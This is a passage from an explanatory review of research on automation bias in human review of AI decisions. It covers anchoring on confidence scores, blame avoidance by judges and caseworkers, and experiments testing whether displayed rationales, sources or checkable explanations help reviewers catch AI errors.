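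The formula treats the reviewer's own estimate as fixed, but a reviewer who sees the AI's answer before examining the case may never form a separate estimate, or may form a worse one because the work no longer seems necessary.

### Is following the AI a bias at all?

Many papers describe any movement toward an AI's answer as *anchoring*. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025), the behavioral economist Jason Collins argues that this is usually a mistake. Collins contrasts such movement with the best-known demonstration of anchoring, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974. They spun a rigged wheel of numbers and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%. In the formula, their weight on the wheel was 20/55, or about 0.36,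 when it should have been 0. An AI's answer, unlike the wheel, normally contains information about the case.

Collins makes the argument using a 2022 paper by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the test, they reversed some of the AI's predictions, lowering its accuracy to 58%. In a second experiment, the AI was right about 60% of the time. Workers who saw its predictions did worse on the cases it got wrong than workers who had no AI. The researchers took this as evidence that anchoring does harm.

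But Collins points out that the only way to avoid any such loss is to ignore the AI completely. The workers had good reason to trust it, since the researchers had vouched for it and the practice examples supported this. Collins calls their trust a *prior*, a reasonable starting belief that people revise as they learn more. The same trust made them much more accurate on the cases the AI got right. Changes to the procedure that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, and total accuracy barely changed. Collins adds that agreement with the AI alone can't show whether people adjusted too little from its answer or deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to. Collins also doesn't accept that people generally rely on AI too much. In most statistical prediction tasks the AI is better than the person, and people who are allowed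 to change its forecasts often make them worse, so Collins thinks anchors are usually too weak.

The objection is right that a low catch rate is not by itself evidence of irrationality, since a reviewer who follows an AI that is right 90% of the time will repeat some of its errors. But an organization that employs reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes still misses those errors, even if every reviewer behaved sensibly given what the screen showed. People can also be reasonable on average and still fail to notice, in a particular case, that the evidence in front of them contradicts the confidence score.

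### Shifting the score and leaving the case alone

The most direct way to measure how much an AI's score sways a reviewer is to change the score and keep the facts the same. Two experiments from 2019 did this with COMPAS, software whose scores many US state courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants recruited online read short profiles of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The profiles listed each person's age, race, sex, charge and criminal history.

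In one experiment, half of the participants saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by 3 points and half saw it raised by 3, with scores kept between 0 and 10. Participants' own risk ratings then averaged 3.88 in the lowered-score group and 5.96 in the raised-score group. Both groups saw the same profiles, so the difference of 2.08 points came from the displayed scores. By the formula, this difference equals *w* times the gap between the two displayed scores. That gap was at most 6 points, so the average weight was about 0.35 or higher.

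The weight of 0.35 is close to what Tversky and Kahneman's participants gave the number on a wheel, but Collins's objection applies. COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly in 65.0% of cases, while participants who saw only the profiles managed 54.2%, and nobody told the participants that the scores had been changed. A weight of 0.35 on a better forecaster may even be too low. The experiment does establish that people who could see the profile did not correct for a 3-point error in either direction.

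The other experiment used real, unshifted scores and tested a written warning. It divided 225 people into three equal groups. Accuracy was 54.2% for those who saw only the profiles, 51.0% for those who also saw the score, and 53.5% for those who saw the score with a disclaimer. Neither the score nor the disclaimer made a statistically significant difference. The disclaimer included a statement, modeled on wording from the Wisconsin Supreme Court, that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classes minority offenders as high-risk. It gave no error rate and did not mention individual defendants. Because this experiment used only real scores, it can't show whether a warning would have reduced the influence of the shifted scores.

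### What wrong answers do to medical experts

The best-known test of whether trained professionals resist an AI's suggestions comes from Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports the figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

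| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. However, the researchers used the first 10 images to establish the system's credibility, so some of this trust is the kind that Collins defends. The table also compares results for right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the same people would have rated those mammograms with no suggestion.

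*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, an earlier study of liver cancer, includes that missing comparison. Pathologists had to tell two types of the disease apart on microscope slides. On the hardest cases, they were right 76% of the time unaided, 94.7% when the AI was right, and 31.0% when it was wrong. On easier cases, the figures were 91.7%, 98.2% and 65.4%. The unaided figures cover all the cases at each level of difficulty, and the cases the AI got wrong may have been harder for people too, so the AI's errors may not explain the whole drop. Still, the pattern fits the formula, under which people who are less sure of their own estimate should rely on the AI more. They do so on hard cases, where they are also least able to recognize that the AI is wrong.

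Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that training can greatly reduce the effect of a misleading risk estimate. Twenty trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented cases and recommended what to do next. For each case, some trainees saw a risk estimate that matched expert opinion, and others saw a misleading one that differed from the matching estimate by at least 33 percentage points. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a matching estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. More senior trainees, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

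The senior trainees trusted the AI selectively. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in its estimate was 5 when the estimate matched expert opinion and 1 when it was misleading. The junior trainees' medians were 4 and 3. In terms of the formula, the weight seniors gave the AI followed its reliability from case to case, and the weight juniors gave it hardly did. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had ten people, who read descriptions instead of images. A risk estimate that contradicts a written report is also easier to spot than one that contradicts a mammogram.

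### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues fitted the weighting formula directly to experts' judgments in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimate, the cells it had marked and some explanatory examples. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system whose detections were very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

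The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells for one kind of DNA test. Of 560 assisted estimates, 29 moved from the wrong side to the correct side in line with the AI, and 38 moved from the correct side to the wrong one. The researchers call those 38 cases, about 7% of the total, automation bias.

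That 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many for which the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong. Among cases where the expert started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the expert accepted the AI's error must be higher. But every expert worked first unaided and then with the AI, and nobody repeated the task unaided. People's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 38 might have gone from right to wrong even without the AI.

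In the fitted formula, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. The 0.44 probably somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because an expert who looks at an image again will tend to move toward the true percentage, and so toward any AI estimate that is roughly right, even without seeing it.

Experts crossed to the wrong side 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But the countdown raised the weight they gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48, and when they followed the AI to the wrong side, their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The researchers interpret the higher weight as stronger anchoring. Part of the increase may be sensible, since the experts' unaided estimates were worse under time pressure, and the AI deserves more weight when one's own estimate is worse. Poor advice from the AI still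 pulled the experts' estimates, though less than good advice did, and this seems less sensible.

### Labels and borrowed confidence

The weight a reviewer gives to advice can also depend on who seems to be giving it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to one of four versions of a grading exercise, each with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Half of the versions attributed the grade to a colleague and half to an AI, with identical student work. The suggested grade was too harsh in some versions, where the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and too lenient in the others, where the student had one right and deserved a 2. The screen marked every answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting.

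In the harsh versions, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade when a colleague had supposedly given the 5, and 1.59 points when an AI had. The difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of the gap under the human label. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the AI label's effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of that gap. In the lenient versions, the label made no significant difference.

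Both groups therefore stayed well short of the fair grade, and the AI label widened the gap modestly. If teachers would otherwise have given the 8, a gap of 1.39 out of 3 points means they gave a colleague's wrong grade a weight of roughly 0.46, and a gap of 1.59 means they gave an AI's a weight of about 0.53. The asymmetry suggests that people don't defer to AI simply because it is AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility when it graded harshly. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the supposed AI less favorably than the supposed colleague in both scenarios.

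A confidence score can change how sure reviewers are of themselves as well as what they decide. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict other people's incomes in three rounds of 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI that stated its confidence, then alone again. When participants worked with the AI, their confidence in their own decisions moved toward the AI's, and this shift lasted into the final round. The shift was smaller for participants who learned after each case whether they had been right.

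An AI's confidence score can undermine any procedure that relies on the reviewer's doubt. A claims handler might refer a case to a senior colleague whenever they feel less than 70% sure. If seeing the AI's "85%" raises their confidence above that threshold without improving their knowledge of the case, they won't refer it.

### Reviewers who resist the score

Outside the laboratory, staff sometimes override an AI in the right places. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that gives each call about possible child abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk calls are flagged "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, which made some scores incorrect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores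 staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

Staff investigated 66% of all calls flagged as mandatory and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Staff still took the tool into account, since the investigation rate for calls that met the mandatory threshold rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterward.

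The staff had advantages that most experimental participants lack. They could hear what the caller said and look up the county's records themselves, including the correct versions of data that had reached the tool with errors. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Because the study was not a randomized experiment, De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these advantages mattered. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the one the tool would have given with the right data, and even that score is only an estimate of the risk to a child.

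People can also give an AI too little weight. In the first stage of Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's calibrated probability that each statement was true and could use the internet. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment improved on the AI's. But when it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

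The researchers traced this under-response mainly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Participants' responses to the AI's number were about right. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern among professional radiologists, who give the AI's predictions too little weight and also treat them as independent of their own information. When a doctor and an AI have looked at the same scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had worked from separate data.

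Participants in the fact-checking experiment also put in less work when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Part of that is a sensible use of time, and the researchers estimate that the lost effort did little harm to accuracy in their task. The lost effort would matter more where a reviewer's job is to find the rare case where a confident AI is wrong.

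A reviewer can under-respond to an AI overall and still over-rely on it when it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer gives every AI estimate a weight of 0.5 when the best average weight would be 0.8, and so uses the AI too little. If the reviewer thinks a false statement is 30% likely to be true and the AI's estimate is 95%, the weighted average is 62.5%, and the reviewer passes the statement. Telling this reviewer to trust the AI more would raise total accuracy but lower the catch rate, and telling them to trust it less would do the opposite. To improve both, the reviewer needs a way to tell when the AI is wrong.

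### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

Reviewers may follow an AI they don't believe in order to avoid blame. A caseworker who rejects a correct warning may have to explain the decision to a superior, while one who accepts a wrong warning can blame the software. This motive changes the reviewer's decision but not their estimate, so the weighting formula doesn't capture it.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk information behind it. Kentucky judges setting bail already heard whether a simple points system rated each defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a state law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The method of calculating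 risk stayed the same. If recommendations affect judges only by informing them about risk, this one should have had no effect, because the judges already had that information.

In fact, decisions not to require money rose by 10 to 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, who had no recommendation. That was an increase of around 50%. Albright explains it with a model in which judges weigh the costs to themselves. In simplified form, a judge requires money when

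$$P(\text{misconduct}) \times \text{blame for misconduct} > P(\text{detention}) \times \text{cost of detention}$$

Suppose a judge thinks that a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct if released, and that the blame would do the judge 8 units of harm. The left side is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. If the right side is 0.5, the judge requires money bail. With a recommendation to release, the judge can share the blame with the legislature, and the harm might fall to 4 units. The left side is then 0.4, so the judge releases the defendant, still believing that the risk is 10%.

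The results fit this account but don't prove it. The recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they felt bound to respect the law. Judges who overrode it also had to give a reason, although a few words over the phone were enough. Researchers could separate these motives by asking reviewers for a private estimate as well as a decision. If the estimate moves toward the AI's, seeing the AI's number has changed what the reviewer believes. If only the decision moves, the reviewer is more likely to be avoiding blame, following rules or doing what is convenient.

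Hiding the AI's verdict prevents a number from influencing the reviewer's estimate. It helps much less when a caseworker will later have to justify every disagreement with the AI, unless the organization also asks for reasons when people agree.

### What to put beside a score

Jain and colleagues tested a screen that showed only the verdict and confidence score. Some organizations use scores to decide which cases a person sees at all. Reviewers who do see a score need to know how often verdicts with that score are wrong, and an AI's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to this. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 scans, of which 10 show cancer. It detects 9 of the cancers and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy scans. It is right on 900 scans, or 90%, but only 9 of its 108 "malignant" verdicts are correct. A doctor who sees "malignant" beside "90% accurate" would badly overestimate the patient's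 risk. It would be more useful to show the doctor "About 1 in 12 scans flagged like this one shows cancer."

The error rate should come from recent cases of the same kind, and the screen should show how many there were. "Right on 17 of the last 20 refusals with this score" is weaker evidence than "right on 850 of the last 1,000," though both are 85%. Extra precision in the score may add little. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the exact probabilities with three levels, which averaged 24%, 57% and 81%, participants were right on 72.5% of statements, compared with 72.3% when they saw the exact figures.

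General warnings that an AI makes mistakes are a weak substitute for error rates. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned said they had noticed errors in the AI's output, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been warned. But the two groups' estimates of how often it was wrong, 24.4% and 20.5%, did not differ significantly. Warnings may make people more alert without teaching them how much to trust the AI. Feedback on individual cases could help more, since it reduced the AI's pull on participants' confidence in Li and colleagues' experiment. But in many jobs, people learn the right answer months later or never.

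Even a perfectly accurate error rate is the same for every case with the same score. To judge when a case is more or less reliable than its score suggests, a reviewer needs reasons for doubt specific to that case. For the canceled trip, "85%" could appear with the note "No doctor has said whether the asthma caused the pneumonia." The handler can tell from the note where to look, but not from the percentage. The note will help only if the AI has identified its own weak point, and an AI that has misread a document will often report no doubt. The staff in Allegheny County did not depend on the tool to explain its errors, because they could check the caller's account and the county's records themselves.

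## Whether a displayed rationale makes reviewers more accurate

A rationale could give a reviewer a reason to doubt the AI's conclusion in a particular case, which a confidence score does not. A claims handler who reads that asthma and pneumonia "are both respiratory illnesses" can see that the refusal depends on a bad argument, which a confidence score of "85%" would not have shown. Many researchers and some regulators have hoped that explanations would generally work this way, on the theory that people will notice bad reasons if the AI has to state them.

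Early experiments seemed to show that a displayed rationale makes reviewers more accurate, because people got more answers right when an AI explained its answers. But in one of those experiments, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that gave explanations, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people follow such an AI more often, including blind trust, would have raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out this problem and found that in every earlier study it tabulated, the AI did better by itself than with a person.

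### An AI no better than its reviewers

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working without the AI had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

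In the main study, some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's verdict and confidence score, and others saw a rationale as well. For the reviews, the rationale was highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. For the LSAT questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument. Participants earned money for each correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they could not do by copying the AI.

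On the beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's verdict and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. The one-point difference was not statistically significant, and rationales made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. When a researcher picked out the most convincing passages in the reviews by hand, participants were no more accurate than with passages chosen by software.

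Overall accuracy stayed flat, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, a rationale for the AI's answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right on 84% of cases, a one-point gain in accuracy on those cases offsets a loss of about five points on the rest.

One possible reason is that the researchers wrote a rationale supporting every LSAT answer choice, in the same tone and at about the same length, so the AI's wrong answers came with arguments as polished as those for its right answers. Few participants seem to have used the rationales to test the AI. In a sample of written comments from people who had seen rationales, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlighting to read faster.

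The exception was the book reviews, where highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on books were ones that people working alone rarely made, and participants saw the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Other experiments also did not find that explanations improved accuracy. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several kinds of explanation in a strategy game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce errors caused by relying too much on the AI, and sometimes increased them, though people finished sooner. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who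 read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not significant.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, accuracy would rise whether explanations improved people's judgment or simply made them agree with the AI more often.

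### Solving a problem and checking a solution

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why explanations often disappoint. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation makes a person and an AI more accurate together than either is alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's verdict. How well it describes the AI's reasoning matters little for a single decision.

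Fok and Weld use a maze as an example of a useful explanation. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the reviewer must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, the reviewer can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished coloring by going through the links.

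In risk prediction, a list of the features that most influenced the AI describes how it reached its prediction but gives the reviewer no way to test it. For example, an AI might predict that a defendant will reoffend and list three previous arrests and an age of 22. The reviewer can confirm both facts in the file, but the prediction may still be wrong, because many people with the same features don't reoffend.

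Many lists of influential words come from software that deletes or masks one word of the input at a time and scores it by how much the model's output changes, a method that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes. A high score therefore means that the verdict depends on the word, but not that it should.

A highlighted passage can be enough to check some answers but not others. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace, the reviewer can accept the answer after reading it. If the AI classifies a movie review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reviewer still has to read the rest, because the critic may conclude that the movie is terrible.

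Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 published comparisons. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in only 5, and in all 5 the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only 3 of the other 24, including two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, and in those 3 the pair also did better when the person saw just the AI's verdict and a confidence score.

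The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and "allows verification" is a matter of degree. They may have been more inclined to see an explanation as verifiable if it had worked. An experiment would provide stronger support if it varied how easy the explanation was to check and kept the problem the same.

### When the flaw is visible

An explanation that can't prove a verdict right might still reveal that the AI reasoned badly. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that this sometimes happens but give two reasons why it rarely helps. An AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong verdict, which leaves the reviewer no cause for doubt. And a reviewer who rejects a verdict because the AI's reason is bad will be mistaken if the verdict is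 right anyway.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this possibility on clinicians in a 2023 *JAMA* study. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the respiratory failure. They worked first without an AI, then with a normal AI on three patients and a deliberately biased one on three others. About half also saw image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI.

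| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without an AI. With the biased AI, the explanations reduced the loss of accuracy by about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but it does show that the explanations fell far short of undoing the harm.

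The bias was visible in the explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand what the explanation means. A clinician has to realize that the AI relied on the highlighted area, recognize that bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis, conclude that the AI is unreliable for this patient, and then make the diagnosis without it. The highlighting helps with the first two steps at most.

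### When checking is worth the effort

Even a checkable rationale does nothing if the reviewer doesn't check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice in which people weigh costs against benefits. Reviewers can solve the problem themselves, verify the AI's answer, or accept it without looking. Accepting takes no effort, so people will verify only if that is cheap enough and a correct answer matters enough to them. A simple formula captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile when

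$$P(\text{AI is wrong}) \times P(\text{check reveals the error}) \times \text{cost of a missed error} > \text{effort of checking}$$

This account would explain the failures in earlier experiments. Judging whether a short review is positive takes little effort, so an explanation can't save much work. Answering an LSAT question takes a lot of effort, but so does evaluating an argument for one of the answers. In both cases, reviewers who want to be sure might as well do the task themselves, and the rest will accept the AI's answer.

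Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory with 731 online participants and a simulated AI. The AI chose one of four exits from a maze and was correct about 80% of the time. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the AI's chosen exit, and others also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall.

Participants who saw only the AI's verdict over-relied on it more on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on hard ones, where solving the maze took much more effort than following the highlighted route. The researchers then varied how easily participants could check the route on the hard mazes.

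| What participants saw besides the chosen exit | Over-reliance on hard mazes |
|---|---|
| Written directions ("left, up, right...") | No different from the verdict alone |
| The whole route, highlighted | Lower than with the verdict alone |
| The route, stopping where it crossed a wall | Lower than with the verdict alone |
| The route, turning blue after it crossed a wall | 0% |

The written directions and the highlighted route contained the same information, so the difference came from the effort needed to use it. Fok and Weld's table could not provide this kind of comparison. The 0% comes from only 15 people, but it suggests that people will not follow an AI if they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

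Over-reliance on hard mazes also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. Someone who expected the AI to be wrong on one maze in five, and who could always spot the error, would gain at most a fifth of a cent per check at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. Another experiment suggests that people value explanations for the work they save. Participants could give up part of their pay to see the AI's route, and they gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

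The mazes were an unusually favorable test, however, because the researchers had drawn the AI's wrong routes through walls, so its mistakes were always visible. A language model that reaches a wrong verdict may write a rationale with no visible gap. The researchers had also tried the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in either one paragraph or five, but they saw no large effect and stopped early. They suspect that five paragraphs were still too easy to skim. That explanation fits the theory, but the clearest support still comes from puzzles.

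Vasconcelos notes in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do.

### Hard to solve and hard to judge

The maze results don't show that rationales help most on difficult cases in general. A big maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one right answer that anyone can recognize. Many difficult cases in medicine or law take no longer to read than easy ones, but are difficult because two answers both look plausible.

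Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied this second kind of difficulty. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, with an AI's verdict on the screen. About half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that counted most for and against it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

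$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. If everyone agrees, *a* is 1 and the difficulty is 0. If the answers are spread evenly over the five professions, *a* is 0.2 and the difficulty is 1.

The researchers analyzed 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified, with difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66. Highlighting reduced over-reliance on the AI for the easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and highlighting may have increased over-reliance for the hardest ones. A reader who is fairly sure that a biography describes a surgeon will notice that the AI gave too much weight to the word "teaching," while a reader who is torn between surgeon and professor may take the same highlight as a reason to agree.

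The two results are compatible if a rationale's usefulness depends on whether the reviewer can recognize an error once the rationale points to it. Everyone could do this in the mazes, however large the grid, but only readers with a firm opinion of their own could do it in the biographies. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use rationales in close cases, where reviewers most need help.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits the same reading. In its experiment, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes with an AI's suggestions. They over-relied on wrong suggestions least when given full explanations, more when given partial ones, and most when given none. A fluent reader can usually check a stated grammar rule against the sentence.

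The kind of explanation can matter too. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports that explanations based on influential features increased over-reliance and did not improve decisions. Explanations based on examples led to better decisions than the feature-based ones, and with them people and the AI together did better than either alone. Examples may help because they let a reviewer compare the case with others without interpreting the AI's weights.

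### Explanations and links in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so their users see rationales all the time. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by watching 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. One participant said they could rely more on an answer if it came with more explanation. Participants also looked for sources and treated contradictions as a sign that the chatbot was unreliable.

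The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search tool that cites web pages. They varied whether each answer was correct, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources.

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' study. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they also reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

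Of the 12 explanations that accompanied wrong answers, 3 contradicted themselves. People followed the wrong answers with these explanations less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. So a rationale can expose an error when it contains a flaw that a reader without special knowledge can see. The evidence is limited because contradictions arose naturally in only three explanations, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

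A source can expose an error only if someone reads it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with an AI search tool in which participants rarely clicked on the links, unlike Warren and colleagues' participants, who could open the documents without leaving the page. Unopened links can also do harm, since people may take them as a sign that the answer is credible.

### Where reviewers look

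A rationale also takes up attention that a reviewer might have given to the evidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, recorded this with eye-tracking glasses at a German hospital. Their 16 participants, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts, examined a staffing schedule and accepted or declined six suggested changes, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of a shift. Every participant used one version with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing," and one without.

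| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time on the suggestions (median share) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Viewing time on the schedule (median share) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, out of 7 (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The explanations shifted people's attention from the schedule to the suggestions, but did not significantly affect how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they felt. The researchers think the explanations reduced the need to check the suggestions against the schedule by hand.

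This change in attention could make planners more or less accurate. A planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" knows what to look for and may find it faster. But a planner would have to look at the schedule to discover that the shift is not overstaffed, or that the nurse is the only one on duty with a particular qualification. The study measured how many suggestions people accepted, not whether they were right to accept them, so it doesn't show which of these happened. Some of the change in attention is unsurprising, since the explanations added text to the part of the screen that people looked at more.

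### Conditions under which a rationale helps

A rationale can raise the catch rate only if reviewers find more fault with it when the verdict is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20% of cases, and reviewers spot a flaw in the rationale for 60% of its wrong verdicts and 10% of its right ones. The odds that a verdict is wrong are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. When a reviewer spots a flaw, those odds become

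$$0.25 \times \frac{0.60}{0.10} = 1.5$$

which means a 60% chance that the verdict is wrong. When the reviewer finds no flaw, the chance falls to 10%. Both results are useful, and the second is a good reason to agree with the AI more often.

But if the AI writes equally convincing rationales for right and wrong verdicts, reviewers will find flaws in both at the same rate. The chance of an error then stays at 20% whether or not they find a flaw, so a convincing rationale is no reason to trust the verdict more. The LSAT arguments are close to this case, while the wall crossings in the maze experiments are close to the ideal. An organization can estimate how often reviewers find flaws in rationales for right and wrong verdicts by giving them old cases with known answers and asking them to mark any flaw they see.

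The rates depend on the reviewer as well as the text. Fok and Weld draw on research by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues on when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. The members need a shared set of terms and rules, enough information to reach the solution, and enough knowledge to recognize it. The person with the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The claims handler in the insurance case met the knowledge condition just by knowing that asthma and pneumonia are different illnesses.

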